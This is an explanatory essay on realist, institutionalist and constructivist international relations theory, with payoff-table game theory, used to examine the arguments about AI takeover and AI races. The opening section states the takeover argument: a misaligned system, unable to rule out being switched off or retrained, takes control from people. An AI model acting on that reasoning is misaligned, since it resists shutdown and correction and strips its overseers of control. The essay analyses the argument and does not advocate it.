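# Realist assumptions from international relations in arguments about AI takeover and AI races

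## Three theories of how states behave without a government above them

Realism is a family of theories in international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Realists argue that because no government stands above states, states must look after their own safety and so compete for power. Two well-known arguments about advanced artificial intelligence use similar reasoning, though the people who make them usually don't name the theory.

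The takeover argument goes roughly as follows. A company builds an AI system far more capable than its makers, with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. The system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more money, computers and influence. People could switch it off or retrain it, and it cannot make sure that they won't. No court or police force could make both sides keep an agreement. So the system takes control from people once it can do so at an acceptable risk.

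In the race argument, two countries could each build such a system. Both might prefer to go slowly, because rushing makes accidents more likely. But they both hurry, because neither can be sure that the other is going slowly, the first to finish might be able to dictate terms to the second, and no world government could punish a country that cheated.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Instrumental convergence is the claim, developed by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that survival, resources and power are useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of agent will seek them.

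In both arguments, the two sides compete for power because there is no enforcer above them and each is unsure about the other. Scholars of war have disagreed for more than seventy years about what other assumptions that conclusion requires.

### Anarchy and the branches of realism

Anarchy, in this literature, means that no authority above the parties can enforce agreements between them. It does not mean disorder. Two countries with an open border and busy trade still live under anarchy, because if one breaks a treaty, nobody has the power to make it comply. As a result, Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a policy of cooperation that rewards everyone if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not, and states know this.

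Realists disagree about why anarchy should lead to competition. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) made him the leading realist of the early Cold War, argued that states compete because human nature includes a drive for power, a view known as classical realism. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz (1988) described Morgenthau's "rational" statesman as someone who always strives for more power and regards it as an end in itself. On this view, a state seeks more power whether or not anyone threatens it.

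Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains rivalry without a drive for power. His version of realism, called structural realism or neorealism, rests on two assumptions, that the system is anarchic and that states seek to survive. His states are security-seekers, which want power only to be safe. Their situation can push even ordinary governments into rivalry, because nobody is in charge, capabilities are unevenly spread, and a state that neglects its own defence may not last.

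Waltz also separated changes within the system from changes of the system. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he called nuclear weapons the greatest change within the system in modern history, and perhaps in all history. They transformed how some states protect themselves, but anarchy remained. By the same reasoning, a new technology such as AI would change how states compete without ending the anarchy that makes them compete, unless it set one party above all the others.

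In *The Best Defense*, published in The National Interest, Barry Posen divided structural realists by how much power they think states seek in order to be secure. Defensive realists think that states "satisfice", meaning that they struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure. Offensive realists think that states maximise their power, continuing until they reach something like domination of their surroundings. Waltz is nearer the defensive realists, since he expected other great powers to unite against any state that sought too much power. Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera went further than Waltz and argued that war is hardly ever worthwhile.

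### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gave offensive realism its first systematic statement in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He restated it compactly in an interview with Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). The theory has five assumptions:

1. States live under anarchy.
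2. Every great power has at least some means of attacking others.
3. No state can be sure what another one intends, now or later.
4. Every state wants to survive.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they calculate how to reach their ends.

The items in this list produce hostility only in combination. Mearsheimer emphasizes that none of them gives any state a hostile aim. A government that is content with what it has still cannot be sure what a neighbour with an army is planning. If it wrongly trusts the neighbour, it may lose everything, and nobody will come to its rescue. If it wrongly distrusts the neighbour, it wastes money and goodwill. A rational government that puts survival first will therefore prepare for the worst. The best preparation is to be stronger than anyone who might attack, so the government takes chances to gain power at other states' expense. The neighbour reasons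 in the same way. Mearsheimer calls this a tragedy because it would happen even if every great power were satisfied with the world as it is.

The argument depends mainly on anarchy and uncertainty, and Mearsheimer grants that the conclusion fails if either is absent. If states could know one another's present and future intentions, those satisfied with what they have could live together in peace. They could also safely misjudge those intentions if a government above them could come to their aid.

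A government might try to prove its goodwill by buying only weapons that are useless for attack, but Mearsheimer doubts that such weapons exist in any meaningful sense. In the last decade of the Cold War, some European experts urged NATO to adopt a "defensive defense", with forces too immobile to invade anyone. NATO never seriously pursued it, because those forces could not have stopped a Soviet offensive either. Mearsheimer adds that even perfect proof of goodwill today would not guarantee a government's future intentions, since leaders change their minds and other leaders may hold office in ten years. Jervis made the same point in 1978. Theorists call this a commitment problem, because a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it may later want to break.

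Mearsheimer's interviewers put it to him that he jumps from uncertainty to the rationality of aggressive behaviour, and he agreed that this is precisely his argument. Most of his critics reject this step. One can accept that a state never knows its neighbour's intentions and still think that a strong defence, or a treaty with inspections, is a better response to that uncertainty than expansion.

Offensive realism assumes, however, that great powers calculate rather than act recklessly. Mearsheimer himself opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 because he expected a debacle. He argues that great powers aim to dominate their own region, and that control of the whole globe is "virtually impossible", partly because armies have to cross large bodies of water. The takeover argument goes further than he does, since it ends with an AI system in control of humanity's future everywhere.

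The theory is still current. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) surveys 226 years of great-power competition and describes it as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states.

### The security dilemma

The idea behind Mearsheimer's tragedy predates his theory. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) described groups that live alongside each other "without being organized into a higher unity". Each worries about attack and acquires power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a vicious circle begins. Herz ascribed the dilemma to "men, or groups, or their leaders", not just to states, and thought human societies had grappled with it since the dawn of history. If he was right, the reasoning doesn't depend on anything peculiar to governments, which is one reason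 it extends so easily to other kinds of agent.

Scholars now generally use Jervis's definition of the security dilemma, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. This is common between states but rarely a problem inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe. In Jervis's best example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thought they were partly right but had overlooked that the Royal Navy could already cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

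Fear of this kind makes states attend to relative gains, which are measured against what a rival gets. Absolute gains are what a state gets itself. If a trade agreement makes one country 5 per cent richer and its rival 10 per cent richer, both gain in absolute terms, but a realist government in the first country may refuse it because the rival could spend the difference on its army.

### Two games

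Whether frightened parties can cooperate depends heavily on what they stand to gain and lose, which theorists illustrate with two simple games. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For two countries developing AI, cooperating might mean going slowly and defecting might mean hurrying. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

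The prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

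The assurance game, or stag hunt:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second name comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Here mutual cooperation is everyone's first choice, and the only reason to defect is the fear that somebody else will. Let *p* be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating brings you 4*p* on average, and defecting brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore better only when *p* is greater than two thirds. Two players who both want the stag will still chase rabbits if each thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of cooperating.

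Jervis used these two games to argue that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings larger gains, when mutual defection does more harm, when there is less to lose from being exploited or to gain from exploiting, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. In the second table, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction he describes (4 to 5, 0 to 1, 3 to 2, or 2 to 1) lowers the chance of cooperation you need from the other side from two thirds to one half.

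He thought the most important factor was how much harm a state would suffer if it were exploited. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, and so gives its neighbours less to fear. Americans who argued over the hydrogen bomb disagreed mainly about this harm. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that if the Soviets got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". People who disagree about an AI race often disagree about how much harm falling behind would do.

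Players may also mistake one game for the other, or leave out a cell of the table. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared three cases: Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, and both build. The writer conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but preferred this to letting Russia build alone, and so concluded that Britain should build. The memorandum left out the case in which neither country built.

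A concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each player counts every point the other gets as a loss of half a point. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to each, while defecting against a cooperator is still worth 3, because the victim gets nothing. Mutual defection is worth 1, and being exploited is worth −1.5, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. With these payoffs, this happens once players count a rival's point as a loss of more than a quarter of a point, so a fairly mild rivalry is enough to undermine cooperation that both would otherwise prefer.

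### Liberal institutionalism

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the central statement of liberal institutionalism. Keohane accepted much of the realist picture, including that states are self-interested and live under anarchy. But he argued that they can still avoid mutual defection by setting up institutions, meaning lasting rules and organisations, which make agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to detect. These institutions do not need the power to punish, because governments can themselves punish a state that breaks its word by withdrawing their cooperation or refusing to deal with it.

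This depends on repetition. Jervis had already noted that defection is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet once, but not if they play it indefinitely. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, the payoffs in the first table give a player who cheats 2 more points in the first round (5 instead of 3) and 2 fewer in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half.

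Monitoring matters for the same reason. If the victim takes two rounds to notice, the cheat collects the 5 points twice, and the chance of a further round has to be at least 71 per cent for cooperating to remain the better choice. An inspectorate that cuts the delay back to one round can make cooperation possible, even if the parties trust each other no more than before and still have no government above them.

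This works only if states care mainly about absolute gains, expect to interact again, and someone can see what the other side is doing. It fails if a single defection settles matters permanently, because the victim never gets to retaliate. The race and takeover arguments both involve something like this, since in each the winner may gain lasting power over the loser. Mearsheimer's objection is more general. He accepts that institutions serve some useful purposes but thinks they cannot meaningfully reduce uncertainty about intentions. Keohane and Martin defended the institutionalist position against him in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995).

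### Constructivism

Realists and institutionalists both take what states want as given. Constructivists hold that shared ideas and past dealings form states' interests, including whether they regard each other as enemies. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Alexander Wendt (1992) argued that people act towards others according to what those others mean to them, and that anarchy and the distribution of power do not determine that meaning. British missiles had a different significance for the United States than Soviet missiles did. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are weaker neighbours of the United States.

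Wendt makes his main argument through a story about two strangers, ego and alter, who meet for the first time. Each wants to survive and has some capabilities, but neither has an inborn wish for conquest. A realist, Wendt supposes, would advise each to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that a fatal mistake is always possible, even among fellow citizens, and that society could not exist if people acted on such possibilities. People act on probabilities, and before the first meeting ego and alter have nothing to base a probability on. So ego makes a gesture, perhaps advancing or laying down arms. Alter interprets it and responds, ego interprets the response, and each exchange adds to what they expect of one another. They become enemies, with good reason to fear each other, if the exchanges go badly for long enough, but a different relationship develops if they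 go well.

Wendt makes the same point with an example about aliens. If they arrived with a thousand ships and destroyed New York, people would conclude they were hostile. If one ship came with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would stay alert but probably try to reassure the visitors, if only to avoid making an enemy of a dangerous stranger. In terms of the assurance game, Wendt is asking how the players arrive at *p*. Mearsheimer's government cannot establish *p*, so it acts as if *p* were low. Wendt argues that the players produce *p* through their actions, so a first move based on worst-case fear helps bring about the worst case.

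The payoffs can shift too. Wendt describes a range of security systems that are possible under anarchy. In a competitive system, each state sees the other's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each is indifferent to how the other fares, which is roughly what institutionalists assume. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all, so one state's gain can count as a benefit to the others. Wendt regards self-help, the realist rule that each state must see to its own safety, as an institution that states have built through their practice and as one form that anarchy can take.

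Much here depends on the assumption that ego and alter are peaceful. Wendt then drops this assumption and considers what happens when one state is a predator. He calls the argument from predation "straightforward and compelling", and says that one predator will beat a hundred pacifists because nothing guarantees their safety under anarchy. The others then have to arm, even if they would have preferred not to. How bad this gets depends on how states already see one another. Those that identify with one another can meet the predator together, while those that have learned to distrust everyone will struggle to form an alliance. It also depends on why the state became a predator. If it did so because others had victimised it, reassurance and better treatment may change it back. If the cause lies inside the state and does not respond to how others behave, the rest must go on competing until someone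 destroys the predator or it changes from within.

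## How scholars disputed the step from anarchy to conflict, 1978 to 2025

States have always existed under anarchy and have spent much of that time at peace, so anarchy alone cannot explain why they fight. In 1978, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" He and later scholars tried to identify what else must be true for frightened states to become enemies. Their answers concern military technology, how long states expect to keep dealing with each other, how much each minds the others' gains, and whether any of them wants more than safety. All four also come up in arguments about AI.

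### Attack, defence and Jervis's four worlds

Jervis's own answer starts from the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defence has it when the reverse is true. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state needs to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

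Whether an arms race dies down depends on how much defence spending it takes to offset a dollar of attacking forces. Suppose it takes 60 cents. If one country spends an extra dollar, its neighbour responds with 60 cents, the first country responds with 36 cents, and the increases keep shrinking until the two have spent about $2.50 in total. If it takes $1.20, each response is larger than the last, and the race continues until one country runs out of money.

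Any advantage to striking first matters most in a crisis, when a government that thinks war is likely has a reason to start it and knows that its opponent has the same reason. Jervis compared this to a policeman in a dark alley meeting a suspect who appears to be holding a weapon.

He then asked whether attacking forces look different from defensive ones. If they do, a state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours, and can learn something about a neighbour from what it buys. Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

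| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defensive forces look the same | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but states can often all be safe at once |
| Attacking and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; others get some warning | Doubly stable |

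Jervis thought that for most of history defence had the advantage, but offensive and defensive forces were hard to tell apart. Fortifications usually made attacking harder than defending, but the armies that supported them could also invade. He found no perfect case of the doubly dangerous world, where attack has the advantage and the two kinds of force are hard to tell apart. Europe before 1914 came close, because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns heavily favoured defence. If the leaders had understood this, Europe would have been in the doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage and the two kinds of force are easy to tell apart. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can therefore be as dangerous as a real advantage.

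His nuclear examples show that two countries with the same quarrel and similar bombs could face a severe security dilemma or a mild one, depending on technical details such as where they kept the bombs. When two countries deter each other with nuclear weapons, each relies for its safety on being able to retaliate against the other's cities. A shield over one's own cities then works as an offensive measure, since a country that no longer fears retaliation can threaten others freely. Missiles in submarines come close to being purely defensive. In 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and nobody would use them to hunt the other side's submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Land-based missiles can hit cities in retaliation or other missiles in a first strike, so other countries can learn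 little from them about their owner's intentions.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states are worst off when attack has an intermediate advantage, whereas most scholars after Jervis assumed that they are worse off the greater the advantage. Where attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. At intermediate levels, states have to arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that do occur are longer and more destructive. Jervis had also expected wars to be quick where attack dominates, but he thought this made cooperation harder, because easy victories are tempting and a state that could lose a war in weeks can't wait for clear evidence before it reacts to a rival's weapons. The two positions are compatible, since Trager assesses the total losses from anarchy and Jervis was asking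 when states can cooperate.

### The weight of the future

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and Keohane's *After Hegemony* both looked for an answer in repeated interaction. The threshold of one half worked out earlier is one case of a general condition. Let *T* be the temptation payoff, for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector. These are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, which combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round.

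If both players again punish any defection by defecting for good, cooperating throughout is worth

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*).

Defecting now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, as before.

The formula omits *S*, although Jervis thought that the harm from being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. The formula shows whether a player should cheat an opponent who is certain to cooperate until cheated. It leaves out the fear that the opponent may defect first, and it assumes that the victim of a defection survives to retaliate. Repetition also makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply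 however much both value the future.

If players punish a defection by defecting forever, one misunderstanding ends cooperation permanently. Tit for tat, the strategy that won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, is more forgiving. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. This forgiveness lets an opponent alternate between defecting and cooperating, and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. To make that unprofitable, *w* must also be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), which is two thirds here.

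James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future, which helps sustain an agreement, can also delay it. States must agree on a deal's terms before they can keep it, and the terms matter more when the deal will last. A clause worth one extra point per round is worth 2 points in total when *w*, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is 0.5, but 20 when *w* is 0.95. Each side then has more reason to hold out for the better clause.

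### Relative gains

None of this addresses a government that cares how well its rival is doing. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that liberals cannot use a minimal game of this kind to dismiss the realist concern. Joseph Grieco had pressed that concern in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that institutionalists had misunderstood what realists think anarchy does to states. He held that they concentrated on cheating, but that a state also has to worry about a partner that keeps its word, gains more from the deal, and later turns the difference into military or bargaining power.

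Grieco expressed this as a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Here *V* is a state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k*, always above zero, measures how much the gap between the two payoffs matters to the state. He expected *k* to be larger between old enemies than between allies, and larger where a partner could easily convert its gains into power.

The earlier trade agreement was worth 5 per cent to one country and 10 per cent to its rival. The first country values the deal at 5 − 5*k*, so it refuses if *k* is above 1. Neither side was going to cheat, so inspectors can't help. If the rival handed over 2.5 of its 10 points, both would gain 7.5 and the objection would disappear. Concern for relative gains can therefore lead countries to bargain over shares as well as to refuse deals.

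The same formula changes both games. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection keep their values, because neither creates a gap. But with *k* = 1, the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 5 to 10, and the threshold becomes (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or 7/9. In the assurance game, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator becomes 3 + 3*k*. When *k* is above one third, this exceeds the 4 points for mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At smaller values of *k* it remains an assurance game, but the chance that the other player will cooperate must be higher for cooperation to be worthwhile, rising to two thirds plus *k*.

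| *k* | Weight on the future needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Trust needed in a single assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 87% |
| 1/3 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.78 | No level is enough |

The tipping point of 1/3 matches the earlier figure of 1/4 because Grieco's formula also multiplies a state's own points by 1 + *k*. When *k* is 1/3, that multiplier is 4/3, and 1/3 is a quarter of 4/3.

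Grieco held that a state's basic aim is to stop others from gaining on it, but the formula also rewards a state for being ahead. If only falling behind counts, the formula changes the games much less. The temptation in the prisoner's dilemma stays at 5, and the threshold stays at 0.5. In the assurance game, defecting against a cooperator still brings 3 points, less than the 4 for mutual cooperation, so the game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however large *k* is. The players still need more trust (five sixths when *k* is 1), and unequal bargains like the trade agreement remain a problem. But the formula turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma only if states enjoy being ahead, which is close to assuming that they seek power.

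Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Suppose the country that was offered the trade agreement is one of ten and compares itself with the average of the other nine. It gains 5, its partner gains 10 and the other eight gain nothing, so its rivals gain about 1.1 on average. It should therefore sign, whatever its *k*. If it refuses, its partner may sign with another country, and it would then fall behind both.

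Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell, that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. A realist might be dissatisfied with the example because it depends on the country being equally concerned about all nine rivals. If one is a dangerous neighbour and the other eight are small and distant, the country is in nearly the same position as if it had only one rival.

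Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face, especially whether force is a usable option, so theorists need not build it into states' preferences. Even a state that cares only about its own total wealth may refuse a trade deal if a rival might use the profits to attack it. If the state would gain 5 points from the deal and lose 20 in an attack, it refuses when the deal makes an attack more than 25 percentage points likelier. An onlooker would conclude that it cared about its rival's gains. If the rival would lose more from war than it could win, the danger disappears and the same state signs. Grieco found this model constructive but thought that Powell had left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

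### Security-seekers and power-seekers

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller argued that if every state wants only to be safe, no state intends to attack another, and there is nothing to be safe from. Any fear between them is a mistake, and they would all benefit from correcting it. Schweller concluded that realists need to assume that at least some states want more than security. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Andrew Kydd argued that states seeking only security can usually show this to others, so when states do fight, at least one of them is probably seeking power.

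Kydd's argument depends on costly signals, which are gestures that a power-seeker would lose too much by imitating. Suppose a security-seeker has the payoffs of the assurance game and a power-seeker has those of the prisoner's dilemma. If its neighbour trusts it, the security-seeker gets 4 points instead of 2, and the power-seeker gets 5 instead of 1. Trust is therefore worth 2 points to the security-seeker and 4 to the power-seeker. Promises are useless, because the power-seeker has even more reason to make them. A sacrifice that hurts both equally doesn't work either, because one large enough to deter the power-seeker would also deter the security-seeker. A convincing gesture has to hurt the power-seeker more. For example, a country that scrapped its landing craft might lose 1 point if it never meant to invade anyone, and far more if it did.

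States can best judge each other's intentions from their weapons when offensive and defensive forces look different, and Mearsheimer doubts that they ever do. Kydd thought that states could also judge a government's intentions by how it treats its minorities and weaker neighbours, which is evidence that does not depend on weapons.

Offensive realists give Mearsheimer's answer, that such evidence is never conclusive and a mistake may be fatal. The assurance game shows how strong this answer can be. If a player who cooperates with a defector loses 100 points instead of merely gaining nothing, the player must be 99 per cent sure that the other will cooperate, rather than two-thirds sure. A security-seeker will then defect if there is about a one in a hundred chance that the other side is a power-seeker, and no gesture is likely to reduce the doubt much below that.

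But this calculation still gives mutual defection 2 points, which assumes that an arms race would be disappointing but not disastrous. If mutual distrust leads to a war as ruinous as conquest, a state that defects is no safer against a defector and loses a point against a cooperator, so cooperating is better however doubtful the other side is. Someone who reasons from the worst case therefore has to include the war that mutual distrust could cause. Jervis thought conditions were best for cooperation when a state could survive cheating by others but would suffer heavily if cooperation collapsed.

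A few power-seekers can also make security-seekers rivals of one another. Suppose a fifth of all states are power-seekers and nobody can tell which. In the original assurance game, a security-seeker that expects all the others of its kind to cooperate sees an 80 per cent chance that another state will cooperate, which is above the two thirds needed to make cooperation worthwhile. If a quarter of the security-seekers defect out of fear, the chance falls to 60 per cent and the rest should defect too, so all the states become rivals even though four in five want only to be safe.

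In *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong* (2018), Davide Fiammenghi holds that Schweller misread Waltz on this point. As Fiammenghi reads him, Waltz never assumed that all states want only security. He thought that states want many different things and will keep competing unless all or nearly all of them become permanently peaceful. This resolves Schweller's puzzle, but Waltz's argument then needs a premise about what states want as well as one about anarchy, because anarchy gives the parties no reason to compete if every party is peaceful, will remain so, and knows this of the others.

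### Slenzok's objections to Mearsheimer

Mearsheimer draws a harsher conclusion than Waltz from much the same assumptions. In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (2025), Norbert Slenzok collects other scholars' objections to Mearsheimer's reasoning and adds several from economics.

One objection distinguishes having power from trying to get it. A state that already dominates its region may well be safer for it, but trying to dominate gives neighbours a reason to arm and unite against the state. Four of the five attempts that Mearsheimer discusses failed. A government that put survival first would have to weigh the safety it might win against the danger of trying. Great powers have the least need to take that risk because they are, by definition, hard to conquer.

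Slenzok accepts that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, but he points out that the same is true in business, where entrepreneurs still make good guesses about what their customers will want. Mearsheimer's conclusion that states seek to expand depends on their assuming the worst about each other. Slenzok follows Shiping Tang in treating this as a sixth assumption, which does not follow from the other five. He adds that it conflicts with the assumption that states are rational, since Mearsheimer's rational states consider what other states want. They can't plan if they have no way to find this out, and if they do have a way, peaceful states can let others know they are peaceful.

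The second half of that dilemma is hasty, because a government may know enough about a neighbour to plan for it but not enough to stake its existence on the neighbour's goodwill. Similarly, a player who is 95 per cent sure that the other will cooperate knows a good deal, but not enough to risk losing 100 points. Whether Mearsheimer's conclusion follows therefore depends on how much a government would lose if it trusted a neighbour wrongly, and on what it would give up to avoid that loss.

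Slenzok mainly criticizes Mearsheimer for treating security as worth any sacrifice. Governments also want schools, pensions and votes, and each additional tank adds less security than the last but costs just as much, so a rational government will stop buying them at some point. Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that nothing short of regional dominance counts as security, which implies that a government wouldn't care whether it ran Turkey or a small Baltic state that depends on its allies. Glenn Snyder made a milder version of this criticism in 2002, writing that aggression follows from Mearsheimer's assumptions only if great powers place a very high value on security.

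It is also unclear whose survival is at stake. Mearsheimer defines a state's survival as keeping its territory and political independence, and calls this a precondition for its other goals. Slenzok replies that people can lose their state and be better off, as North Koreans might be if South Korea annexed the North. Leaders usually outlive the wars they lose, while their citizens suffer the consequences. The United States, Russia and China, whose behaviour the theory is mainly supposed to explain, have very little reason to fear invasion.

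Tang noticed a further inconsistency, which Slenzok takes up. Mearsheimer's states look decades ahead when they prepare for conflict, but only a short way ahead when offered cooperation. On his account, for example, the United States must act now to stop China from dominating Asia because China might one day put missiles in Mexico. In the repeated game, a state that worries about the distant future has a *w* close to 1, well above the threshold of 0.5 and above the 7/9 that it needs if *k* is 1. A realist can reply that a patient state has more to lose from a defeat that ends the game. That is a good reply where one defection could be decisive, but it is weak for ordinary treaties because a state can survive being cheated.

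Some of Slenzok's case relies on claims about self-interested politicians and ill-informed voters that he admits are open to dispute. His argument about the price of security doesn't need them. But that argument doesn't refute Mearsheimer outright, because a finite loss can still be large enough to justify guarding against a small chance that peace breaks down. Mearsheimer's case then depends on estimates of how bad conquest would be, how likely it is, and whether expansion makes it less likely.

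### Fiammenghi's objections to Wendt

Fiammenghi mainly criticizes Wendt, whose claim that anarchy is what states make of it can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that relations between states are social and that what states want can change. Fiammenghi calls this trivially true and says that Waltz knew it. The stronger reading is that all the states in a system share a set of norms that determine whether they fight. Wendt defended this reading in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), where he described a Hobbesian culture of enemies, a Lockean culture of rivals and a Kantian culture of friends. Fiammenghi thinks that it is wrong, and that Wendt made it look plausible by treating shared ideas as shared norms.

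When Germany invaded Belgium in May 1940, both governments knew that they were enemies, and in that sense they shared an idea. But Belgium was only defending itself, which doesn't mean it had adopted a norm of conquest. Wendt wrote that aggressors like Hitler force peaceful states to comply with Hobbesian norms, which makes self-defence a kind of conformity. If states can fight without sharing any norms, one aggressor can start a conflict whatever the others believe.

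Waltz could explain why states with very different values often act alike. Two governments that detest each other's ideology may still ally against a third that threatens both, and their successors may do the same centuries later under different ideologies. Even if none of them wants power for its own sake, their responses to what the others might do are enough to produce this pattern.

Fiammenghi also argues that Wendt came to accept Waltz's view. Wendt had treated the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War as temporary lapses from a Lockean culture that began in 1648, but Fiammenghi thinks there are too many other exceptions for that description to be accurate. In 2003 Wendt argued that a world state was inevitable because any other arrangement would remain exposed to violence by rogue great powers. That is very close to saying that anarchy stays dangerous as long as some states are willing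 to use force.

These objections weaken Wendt's three cultures more than his story of ego and alter, since two strangers who have just met need no common norms to learn what to expect of each other. Fiammenghi agrees that states become enemies or friends through their dealings, and asks how else they could. But a government facing a stranger must decide whether to wait for those dealings or assume the worst beforehand. In Fiammenghi's account, the security dilemma builds up through action and reaction, and anarchy does not make states assume the worst from the outset. He is therefore closer to Wendt than to Mearsheimer on the first meeting.

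## What the record of states shows about the three theories

Researchers have tested these theories by comparing whole systems of states over centuries, and by counting which pairs of states fought and which did not. Because they cannot run experiments on states, they have difficulty establishing causation in almost every test. If states that arm go to war more often, arming may cause war, or states may arm because they expect war. Signatories may likewise keep to a treaty because it restrains them, or because only states already willing to comply signed it.

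### Balancing against the strongest state

Waltz expected states to balance, by building up their own forces or forming alliances, against any power that threatened to dominate the rest. He thought they had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) tested the claim elsewhere through eight case studies, including Assyria, ancient India, the rise of Rome, China's Warring States and East Asia before 1900. The contributors asked whether power ended up spread among several states and, separately, whether states had tried to stop the strongest one. In these cases, a single power repeatedly came to dominate. The editors also surveyed more than forty state systems across 7,500 years. According to Oxford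 University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional in escaping domination by one power.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Every neighbour of a rising empire gains if someone stops it, but each would rather another did the fighting. If a neighbour would lose 12 points by stopping the empire, and each of five neighbours would gain 10 from the result, none will do it alone, though together they would gain 50. The empire can also buy off one neighbour with a share of the spoils, or bribe officials inside another. States often can't tell which rising power is the main danger, and by resisting the old one they may help a new one rise. Copying a rival's better army or tax system hurts powerful people at home, who resist the reform.

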